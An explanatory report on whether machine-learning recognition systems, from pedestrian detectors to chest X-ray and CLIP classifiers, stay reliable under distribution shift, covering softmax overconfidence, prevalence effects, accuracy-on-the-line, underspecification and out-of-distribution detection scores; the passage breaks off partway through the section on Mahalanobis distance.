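# Can AI Systems Reliably Tell Humans from Non-Humans? Recognition of People and Health When the Inputs or Categories Change

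## How software decides that something is a person or that a patient is healthy

Automatic recognition is the use of software to sort sensor data into categories. Driver-assistance systems mark pedestrians in camera images, hospital programs flag X-rays that may show disease, wristbands check the pulse for irregular rhythms, and identity checks test whether a living face is in front of the camera. Nearly all of these systems use machine learning. Engineers collect and label examples rather than write a rule for what a person looks like, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels.

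Categories learned in this way work best on inputs that resemble the training examples. New data may differ from those examples when a hospital buys a new scanner, a clinic takes in different patients, an object appears that nobody thought to include, or doctors redefine a disease. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. How reliable a label such as "person" or "healthy" is after a shift depends on how the model calculated it.

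### From pixels to a share for each label

An image classifier with three labels, person, dog and car, might receive a photograph of a street corner as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. In a convolutional neural network, a common design for image software, small filters slide across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds the products. A filter with positive weights along the top and negative weights along the bottom gives a large result wherever a bright area lies above a dark one, so it detects horizontal edges.

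Such a network learns these weights during training. Its early layers end up with filters that resemble edge detectors, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Later layers work on the output of earlier ones and respond to patterns that look more like actual objects. Between them, pooling layers replace each small neighbourhood with a summary, usually its largest value, so that moving the object by a few pixels matters less. Another design, the transformer, cuts the image into square patches and learns which patches are relevant to which others. It builds in fewer assumptions about images, so it typically needs more training examples.

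Either design reduces the photograph to a list of learned features. A last layer then computes one weighted sum of those features for each label. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) lays out the same chain and gives these sums their usual name, logits. Suppose the street corner yields scores of 4 for person, 1 for dog and 0 for car. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares:

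share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

The number e is about 2.718, so the three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 93.6% for person, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for car. The software usually picks the label with the largest share, and people commonly read that share as the model's confidence.

If a picture shows a mannequin whose head, upright outline and coat produce the same three scores, the output is again 93.6% person. The shares must sum to one whatever the camera recorded, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 are all much lower, yet they give the same three percentages. Softmax therefore removes any information that the overall level of the scores might have given about a poor match.

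A closed-set classifier is a model that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of labels. Forcing the labels' scores to sum to one is reasonable only if the labels cover everything that can happen. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) states this condition for radio signals, but no fixed list covers everything that can appear on a street corner. An input outside the list still gets one of its labels. In Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), a network with 1,000 labels from the ImageNet picture collection labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark.

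Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low share for every label, so requiring a minimum share fails to screen out most strange objects. Training is part of the reason. The standard procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the share it gave to the correct label, so a share of 93.6% gives a penalty of 0.07 and a share of 1.7% gives a penalty of 4.07. Every training picture has a correct label on the list, so the penalty always pushes some label's share towards 100%, and "none of the above" is never the right answer. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) traces the closed list to this combination of softmax and penalty, and adds that confidence in a wrong label can be arbitrarily high for an input far from all the training examples. Engineers can add an "other" label and fill it with pictures of mannequins,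 statues and posters. This helps with the kinds of object they include, but no collection can hold every object that is not a person, a dog or a car.

### Boxes, thresholds and scan readers

A car's software must determine where a person is, as well as whether one is present. An object detector supplies the location. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced in 2016. According to *YOLO26* (2025), it is now used in driving, surveillance and medical imaging. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The network divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts several boxes, each with a position, a width and a height, along with a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each label. A step called non-maximum suppression then deletes overlapping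 duplicates and keeps the best box.

In the original design, the software scores each box by multiplying the box confidence by the label's probability. If a box around our pedestrian has a confidence of 0.7 and a probability of 0.936 for "person", its score is 0.66. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the detector discards every box that scores below it.

The threshold allows a detector, unlike a plain classifier, to output nothing. But an empty output is read as "no object here", and a downstream planner cannot distinguish that from an object the detector failed to recognise. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian half hidden behind a pram, with a best score of 0.4, is missing from the output, as if the pavement were empty. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the pedestrian but also adds every poster and bollard that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. No threshold eliminates both missed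 objects and false detections, so someone has to decide which error is worse for the intended use.

Software that reads scans works the same way. Much of the research on chest X-rays uses *CheXpert* (2019), a collection of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Its labels cover 14 observations, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and "No Finding", which is intended to mean that no pathology is present. A typical model, such as the one in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019), takes one X-ray and outputs a probability for each observation. Because a patient can have several conditions at once, the model treats each observation as a separate choice between present and absent. The probabilities of those two labels sum to one, but the 14 probabilities it outputs need not.

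An automatic program produced the labels by searching the radiologists' written reports for set phrases. "No Finding" therefore means that an X-ray looks like those whose reports mentioned no disease. The model has no data on how the patient feels or breathes, and it can label a condition outside the 14 as "No Finding" for the same reason that a mannequin is classified as a person.

### Four kinds of shift

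Statisticians describe these mismatches using x for the input, such as a photograph or a scan, and y for its correct label. P(x) is the mix of inputs that a system receives, P(y) is how common each category is, and P(y given x) is the probability of each label for a particular input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x): the inputs look different | P(y given x): each input keeps its right label |
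| Prevalence shift | P(y): a category becomes rarer or more common | P(x given y): members of each category look as before |
| New-class shift | The set of labels: some y occurs that training never included | The right labels for the old categories |
| Concept shift | P(y given x): the same input now has a different right label | Possibly P(x): the inputs can be identical |

Night-time driving is a covariate shift for a detector trained on footage of daytime streets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out that engineers should expect performance to fall even though pedestrians and all the other categories are familiar. In medicine, a change of equipment can cause the same kind of shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a brain-tumour model trained on images from a high-resolution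 3-tesla research scanner and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines.

Prevalence shift is a change in how often each category appears between training and use. A detector trained on crowded city centres and then used on a motorway will process images with very few pedestrians. Only 8.89% of CheXpert images carry a positive "No Finding" label, according to *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), because hospitals mostly X-ray people who may be ill. A screening programme for the general public would include a much higher proportion of healthy people. *RadEdit* (2023) describes the opposite mismatch, in which models are trained mainly on healthy people and then used on sicker ones.

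The mannequin is a new-class shift for any detector that has no label for mannequins. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the reverse case, in which a food classifier receives a selfie and labels the person as a dish. In medicine, *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) deliberately creates a new-class shift. Its model learns three types of epileptic seizure from recordings of brain activity and then receives recordings of other types.

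Under concept shift, the images stay the same but the correct labels change. If one team labels cyclists as people and another labels them separately, a model trained on the first team's labels will make errors by the second team's standards. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, or in which trainees do the grading at one centre and senior radiologists do it at another. A revised definition of a disease has the same effect. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than adjusting the labels or redoing some of them, because the images alone don't reveal that the labelling rule has changed.

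Which of these shifts can occur depends partly on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues test this by asking whether the label could have come out differently if the image had been edited before anyone labeled it. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" would change, because it depends on how the skin lesion looks. The image causes the label in this case, and the risk is that the people who assign the labels change their habits. A laboratory's biopsy result would stay the same, because it depends on the tissue. Since the disease then causes the image, a rise in the disease produces a prevalence shift in the strict sense of the table.

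These kinds of shift are easy to confuse. A new scanner can change a model's outputs in much the same way as a real rise in disease, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024). But rescaling the outputs to correct for a prevalence shift works only if nothing else has shifted, and a correction for scanner differences fails if the patients have changed. A hospital whose alarm rate doubles therefore has to find out why before it applies a correction.

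Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Yang and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes, while other authors use it for prevalence shift; Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat label shift as a separate problem that needs different assumptions and tools. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use a single definition for new classes and changed labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists a new disease in a pandemic as a covariate shift, on the ground that the patient population has changed. From here on, this report uses the meanings in the table.

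### Measuring the errors

The sensitivity of a disease test is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is what a flagged patient wants to know. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, and it can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a program that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

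Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, so researchers use the AUROC to judge a model across all possible thresholds. The AUROC is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

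In the seizure benchmark, the largest softmax share separated known seizure types from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.551, little better than guessing. The energy score, which is calculated from the raw scores and so keeps the overall level that softmax discards, reached 0.642. Both measures relied on a classifier with only moderate accuracy, which limits how well any such measure could perform. On the known types, 55% to 74% of its answers were correct.

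AUROC can also show how much a model's performance drops at another hospital. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a program that sorts the edges of breast masses into three standard types and uses the result to estimate whether the mass is malignant. Its AUROC for edge type was 0.95 on images from Duke University, where it was trained, but 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on a set from the vendor iCAD. The AUROCs of two other models trained on the same Duke images fell by similar amounts. Moffett and colleagues attribute the drops to shifts in the data and the small size of mammography collections. The equipment differed, since 63 of the 78 Duke test images came from GE machines and all 103 Emory images came from Hologic ones. But each institution also supplied its own edge labels, so a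 concept shift may account for part of the drop.

AUROC does not measure how likely a positive result is to be correct, which is what patients care about most. That likelihood depends on how common the illness is among the people tested. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 20% are ill, and to 1,000 in a screening programme, where 1% are ill. About 69% of positive results would be correct in the clinic, compared with about 8% in the screening programme.

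| Of 1,000 patients | Clinic, 20% ill | Screening, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alarm | 180 | 9 |
| Ill, no alarm | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy, alarm | 80 | 99 |
| Healthy, no alarm | 720 | 891 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 8% |

The test has the same sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and 90% accuracy in both columns. But about two in three alarms are true in the clinic, compared with one in twelve in the screening programme. Healthy people far outnumber ill people in the screening programme, so a 10% error rate among them produces many more alarms than the nine real cases do.

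The same arithmetic changes what a confidence score means. Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and that in a group with that mix, a score of 90% for illness is right nine times in ten, or odds of 9 to 1. In the screening programme, the odds of illness before any scan are 1 to 99, so a patient whose scan the model still scores at 90% has odds of illness of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

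Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They tested each trained model on a balanced set, then on sets in which the most common category was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without correction, accuracy differed from the balanced test by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, a popular measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, differed by up to 0.46. AUROC stayed reliable throughout, as expected from theory, so it is a fair measure of how well a model ranks patients but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

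Godau and colleagues reduced this problem without labelling any new images. They rescaled each model's scores using an estimate of how common each category would be in the new setting, and the average penalty for wrong decisions fell by 25%. The method assumes that the disease looks the same in both places and that the scanners match, so it corrects only for a shift in prevalence. Few researchers seem to use it. Among 53 publications that worked with the same data sets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

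People who build, test and regulate these systems disagree about how to make them dependable. Some expect that training on examples from enough places, people and machines will leave few unfamiliar inputs. Others think unfamiliar inputs will always appear, so a system should detect them and decline to judge them. Some engineers would prefer that safety not depend on the label at all, so that a car brakes for an obstacle whether or not its software can classify it. Still others say that people decide what counts as a "person" or "healthy" and change those decisions over time, so somebody has to keep the software's categories up to date.

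## The view that broader training data will make recognition dependable

Supporters of this view attribute recognition failures to gaps in the training data. A detector that misses pedestrians at night has probably learned from too few night scenes, and a system that misreads children's scans may have learned only from adults' scans. Engineers can collect the missing images, and supporters hope that nearly everything a camera records will eventually resemble something in the training set.

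*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason to think that such gaps can close. Researchers had built a new version of the ImageNet test, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure with new photographs. People score about equally well on both sets, but all 78 standard networks tested did worse on the new one. Since people do well on both, the new pictures are not inherently much harder, and a better-trained model should do well on both too.

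### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested models on unused pictures from the training source and on pictures from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of tests, the points fell close to a single line. Most models were less accurate on pictures from the different source, but models that did better on the training source also did better on the different one, by a predictable amount.

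| Familiar pictures | Shifted pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | The same task with cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
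| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | The same task with cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The points fall closest to a straight line after a rescaling called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 95% becomes 1.64, because 95% of the area under the curve lies below the point 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

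Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a line must appear. Two categories form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a factor α, multiplies their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random push almost never points across the boundary, so it hardly matters. What remains is

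probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × probit(familiar accuracy)

The same rule applies to every classifier. With a ratio of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, accuracy of 95% on familiar data falls to about 88% after the shift, and 99% falls to about 95%.

The rule depends on the shift being unrelated to how the classifier was trained. If the training data include information about the shift, a model can end up above the line, so broader data could help. More data of the same kind do not have this effect. When Miller and colleagues trained models on 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the models moved along the line but did not leave it.

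Taori and colleagues call the height above the line effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy that the line predicts

They introduced this measure because simpler comparisons can mislead. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Comparing each model with the line separates the effect of the shift from the effect of being a better model to begin with. Suppose a standard network and a more robust one both score 75% on ImageNet. If the standard network lies on the line and drops 12 points on ImageNetV2, the line predicts 63% for both. If the more robust network drops only 6 points, to 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

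By this measure, most of the training techniques that Taori and colleagues examined did not help with natural shifts, where nobody had artificially altered the pictures. Only training on more diverse data helped across several of these shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1. Two networks trained on the same 300 million Google pictures scored +1.1 and −0.2 points, so a large amount of data did not guarantee a gain.

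### Labels written in words

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger gain. The team trained its model, CLIP, on 400 million pictures gathered from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP is a vision-language model, which means it trains on images and text together and can apply labels given to it in words.

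One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. During training, the software compares every picture in a batch of 32,768 picture-text pairs with every text in the batch. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own text and lowers the similarity of all other pairings.

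To classify a picture, the user writes each label as a phrase, such as "a photo of a person". CLIP computes the similarity between the picture and each phrase, multiplies it by a scale factor and applies softmax. Suppose a photograph of a mannequin has a similarity of 0.26 with "person" and 0.20 with "car", and the scale factor is 100. The scores are 26 and 20, and "person" gets 99.8%. If the user adds the label "mannequin" and its similarity is 0.28, the shares become 88% for mannequin and 12% for person. The user can add the label without retraining the model or collecting labelled pictures of mannequins, but CLIP can still only choose from the labels on the new list.

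The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled pictures, matching a well-known network that had trained on them. On seven test sets with natural shifts, CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot fully check these results, because OpenAI has not released the training pictures and some test pictures might be among them. Radford and colleagues did their own search for duplicates and found a median overlap of 2.2% per test set, which rarely changed the overall accuracy by more than 0.1%.

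Letting users write any label creates another risk, because the choice of labels can change whether a model recognises someone as a person. Radford and colleagues ran CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces, with a list that contained descriptions by race and gender, three labels related to crime, and the labels "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP gave 4.9% of the people one of the four animal labels. The rate was about 14% for faces that the collection categorised as Black and under 8% for every other group. CLIP also often gave children and teenagers crime or animal labels. With the same model and pictures, adding the label "child" cut the share of three- to nine-year-olds given either kind of label from 35.0% to 4.3%.

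### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the use of text during training, the use of text labels after training, and the training method, which compares pairs.

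To test the effect of text, the researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. On most of the shifted tests, the two models had roughly the same accuracy for a given accuracy on the standard test, and both were far below OpenAI's CLIP by this measure. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

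The next experiment kept a more varied set of pictures but removed most of the language. A CLIP model trained on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted tests. A substitute model first learned from the same pictures without captions, then learned labels from the roughly 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with about the same effective robustness. Over a hundred experiments with different label wordings, including random extra words, produced no real gain in effective robustness, and neither did comparison-based training on ImageNet pictures alone. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation.

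The remaining possible cause was the kind of pictures. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data is the main cause, and that text helps indirectly, because captions spare engineers from having to label a varied collection consistently. This strongly supports the view, with two reservations. First, the accuracies in these experiments were far below those of OpenAI's CLIP, whose own data the team could not vary. Second, replacing one collection with another shows that the collection matters, but not which kinds of variety in it are responsible.

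Radford and colleagues themselves call the hope that a varied enough collection will make all data familiar "a naive assumption". CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, because its training set contained almost nothing like them. It was also weak at recognising traffic signs, judging the distance to the nearest car and finding tumours in lymph node tissue. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms CLIP's advantage on natural shifts, but CLIP models generally did no better than standard ones on the paper's other tests.

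Research on newer vision-language models has not settled whether broader training data makes recognition dependable. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, survey research up to May 2025 on very large models trained on broad data and still list distribution shift among the challenges to reliability. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), who experiment with newer CLIP models in *ClusterMine*, argue that a fixed list of labels can become less relevant after deployment and that official category names are often incomplete or arbitrary. Their program groups pictures by appearance, matches each picture to words from a large dictionary, and keeps the most common word in each group.

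They then tested whether the chosen words helped a broadly trained model to separate ImageNet pictures from pictures of other things. The words helped, but with a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet pictures, the model still wrongly accepted about 25% of the others on average, compared with 35% for a standard method that used the official names.

### Collecting failures and retraining

In practice, engineers broaden the data a little at a time, in repeated cycles. A team releases a model and records the situations in which it seems to go wrong, such as when a driver brakes where the software detected nothing, a radiologist overrules a result, or a camera and a radar give conflicting readings. Staff label these cases, search the stored recordings for similar ones, and add the new examples to the training set. They then retrain the model and check it against both the old tests and the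 newly collected failures before releasing it.

If a detector keeps missing pedestrians behind prams, the team might find 2,000 such scenes, train on 1,500 and keep 500 to test whether the problem is gone. Labelling is slow, so it helps to know which scenes to label first. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to predict accuracy on shifted data from how often separately trained models agree, which could help staff find weak areas before labelling data from them.

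The loop can only correct failures that someone notices. A mannequin with a 93.6% share for "person" has no low score to prompt a review, and a scan wrongly marked healthy may not be caught for months, if ever. Retraining on a narrow set can also reduce accuracy on other kinds of images. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer to CLIP using ImageNet's training pictures, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on drawings and other renditions and by 3.8 points on objects in unusual positions. A team that retrains on last month's failures therefore has to include the rest of the collection and rerun the old tests.

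### Too many rare cases

Tamang and colleagues call it impractical to cover every case a model will encounter in use. Rare cases can be common together. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual street scene, and a car encounters each kind once in 10 million kilometres. It will encounter one of the 1,000 every 10,000 kilometres on average, but a fleet would have to drive a billion kilometres to collect 100 examples of a single kind.

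Supporters can reply that the same billion kilometres also yield 100 examples of each of the other 999 kinds. A large fleet covers that distance, and engineers can stage or simulate scenes that remain scarce. But suppose there are also a million kinds that each occur once in 10 billion kilometres. A car would also meet one of these every 10,000 kilometres, but the fleet's billion kilometres would probably include no example of about 90% of them. Whether the loop can catch up depends on how quickly the number of kinds grows as they get rarer, and nobody can determine that from the failures already collected.

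A better reply is that a model need not see every case, because it can apply what it learned elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found some support for this in the wildlife photographs. Models trained first on ImageNet followed a different line, relating accuracy at familiar cameras to accuracy at new ones, from models trained only on wildlife. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's wider range of camera angles helped the models cope with cameras in new places. On satellite images, which all look straight down, training on ImageNet first raised accuracy but left the models on the same line as those without it. What a model learns from varied data seems to carry over when the data includes the kind of change the model meets later. Road tests and robotaxi records are needed to show whether this holds for recognizing people on real streets.

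### Models that tie on the usual test

The other objection applies even when the data contain everything needed to learn the right category. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Similarly, x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both solve the equation x + y = 10, but they give different values of x − y.

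One pedestrian detector might rely on the outline of the whole body and another on a pair of moving legs. If everyone in the training pictures walks, the detectors can both reach 95% accuracy, but they will give different results when a wheelchair user crosses the road. Which detector an engineer gets may depend on the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

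D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the better-known problem of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. One program for skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks improved its score on the training source, so any procedure that maximises the score would favour them. With underspecification, a model that uses the right features would score just as well, but the procedure doesn't favour it. D'Amour and colleagues tested working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records by changing arbitrary choices such as the seed. The models scored equally well on the usual test, but in every field their results diverged on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

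Miller and colleagues trained many models to find breast cancer in tissue samples, then tested them on samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random seeds were not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not produce a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar slides and accuracy at the new hospital either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy after a shift.

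Supporters of broader data are partly right, because each new kind of example rules out some solutions, as another equation would. Adding x − y = 0 to the first equation leaves only 5 and 5. Similarly, when wheelchair users are added to the training and test pictures, the detector that relies on legs no longer ties for the best score. On the hospital slides, using a computer to vary the training images heavily substantially reduced the spread between models but did not eliminate it.

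But engineers have to know what the training data lacks before they can add it, and they can't learn that from a tie on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly for the behaviour that an application needs, by comparing results between groups of people, trying data from other sources, and changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it should not. A hospital choosing between two slide readers that both score 95% would have to run both on its own slides.

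## The view that a system should detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to judge

People who hold this view expect unfamiliar inputs to keep arriving however large the training set becomes, so they want the software to detect such inputs and leave the decision to someone or something else. Software that reads scans would pass an odd X-ray to a radiologist, and a self-driving car would slow down or check another sensor. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes the failure this is meant to prevent, in which a classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence and nobody has a reason to check it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is an added test that tries to flag inputs unlike the training data.

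The simplest test would reject every input for which the highest probability the system assigns to any category is low. Bendale and Boult's experiments showed that this test fails to reject most unfamiliar objects, and there is also a mathematical reason to distrust the probability.

### Confidence can grow with distance from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction, the share such a network gives its top category approaches 100%.

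The proof starts from the fact that each unit in a ReLU network either keeps its number or replaces it with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies and adds, so each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The possible combinations of kept and zeroed numbers divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

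Now take an input x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The regions have no dents, so a straight path that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them. From that point on,

score of a label = α × (weighted sum of the pixels of x) + constant

As α grows, the constants become negligible, and the gap between the highest score and each of the others widens in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on those gaps. If the constants are zero, doubling the input doubles the scores, so the 4, 1 and 0 that gave 93.6% for "person" become 8, 2 and 0. The exponentials are then 2,981, 7.4 and 1, and the share for "person" rises to 99.7%. Tripling the original input raises it to 99.99%, although the input is no more like a person than before.

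The theorem requires only that no two labels have identical weights in the final region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

Photographs have a maximum brightness, so their pixel values cannot be scaled up indefinitely. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs have such limits. Because of this limit, Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They scaled up pictures of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them, which took a median factor of only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. In each of the four ordinary networks they tested, at least 98.7% of these noise pictures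 still received a confidence above 95%.

Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do not have this problem. Each score in these networks is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, and every bump fades with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores are all close to zero, so each of three labels would get a probability of about a third. Hein and colleagues say that giving ordinary neural networks the same guarantee is an open problem.

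Adding noise pictures to the training set and penalising confident answers to them reduced the overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten labels, and its accuracy did not fall. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs of other kinds of object, its average confidence was 76.4% both before and after. Mannequins look much more like people than noise does, so training on noise is unlikely to help with them.

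### Scores for unfamiliarity

An OOD detector reduces each input to one number and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax share, and researchers still use their method as a baseline. They knew the share was misleading as a probability, since their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually got even larger shares. The AUROC was 0.90 for telling digits from noise and 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes. The share can therefore rank inputs fairly well even when its value is a poor guide to the chance of an error.

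The energy score uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax removes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it so that familiar inputs should have low energy. In its simplest form, with the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, it is

negative energy = log(sum of e^(score) over all labels)

For the scores 4, 1 and 0, the sum is 58.3 and the negative energy is 4.07. The scores −4, −7 and −8 produce the same three shares, but their negative energy is −3.93. Liu and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network one of its own test pictures and a photograph of a house number. The top share was 1.00 for the test picture and 0.99 for the house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

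The energy score tends to work because training raises the correct label's score on pictures like the training examples, which also raises the sum. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted, on average across six collections of outliers, 51% of outliers with the softmax share and 33% with energy.

The ReLU theorem is also a problem for energy. When the scores double from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, the negative energy rises from 4.07 to 8.00, so the detector rates the more distant input as more familiar. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. A mannequin that receives the same scores as a person also passes both tests, because its top share and energy match the person's.

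Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, look one step earlier, at the features from which the last layer calculates its scores. They run the training examples through the network and compute the average features for each label. They also compute a covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies around those averages and which features vary together. The detector then calculates how far a new input lies from each average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

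distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features for the input, μ is the average for a label, and Σ is the covariance matrix shared by all labels. The detector flags an input that is far from every label's average.

Suppose a network has two unrelated features. For people, the features average 10 and 5, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A picture with features 13 and 5 has a squared distance of 3² ÷ 1² = 9, while one with features 10 and 8 has a squared distance of 3² ÷ 3² = 1. Both pictures are three units from the average, but people rarely differ that much in the first feature.

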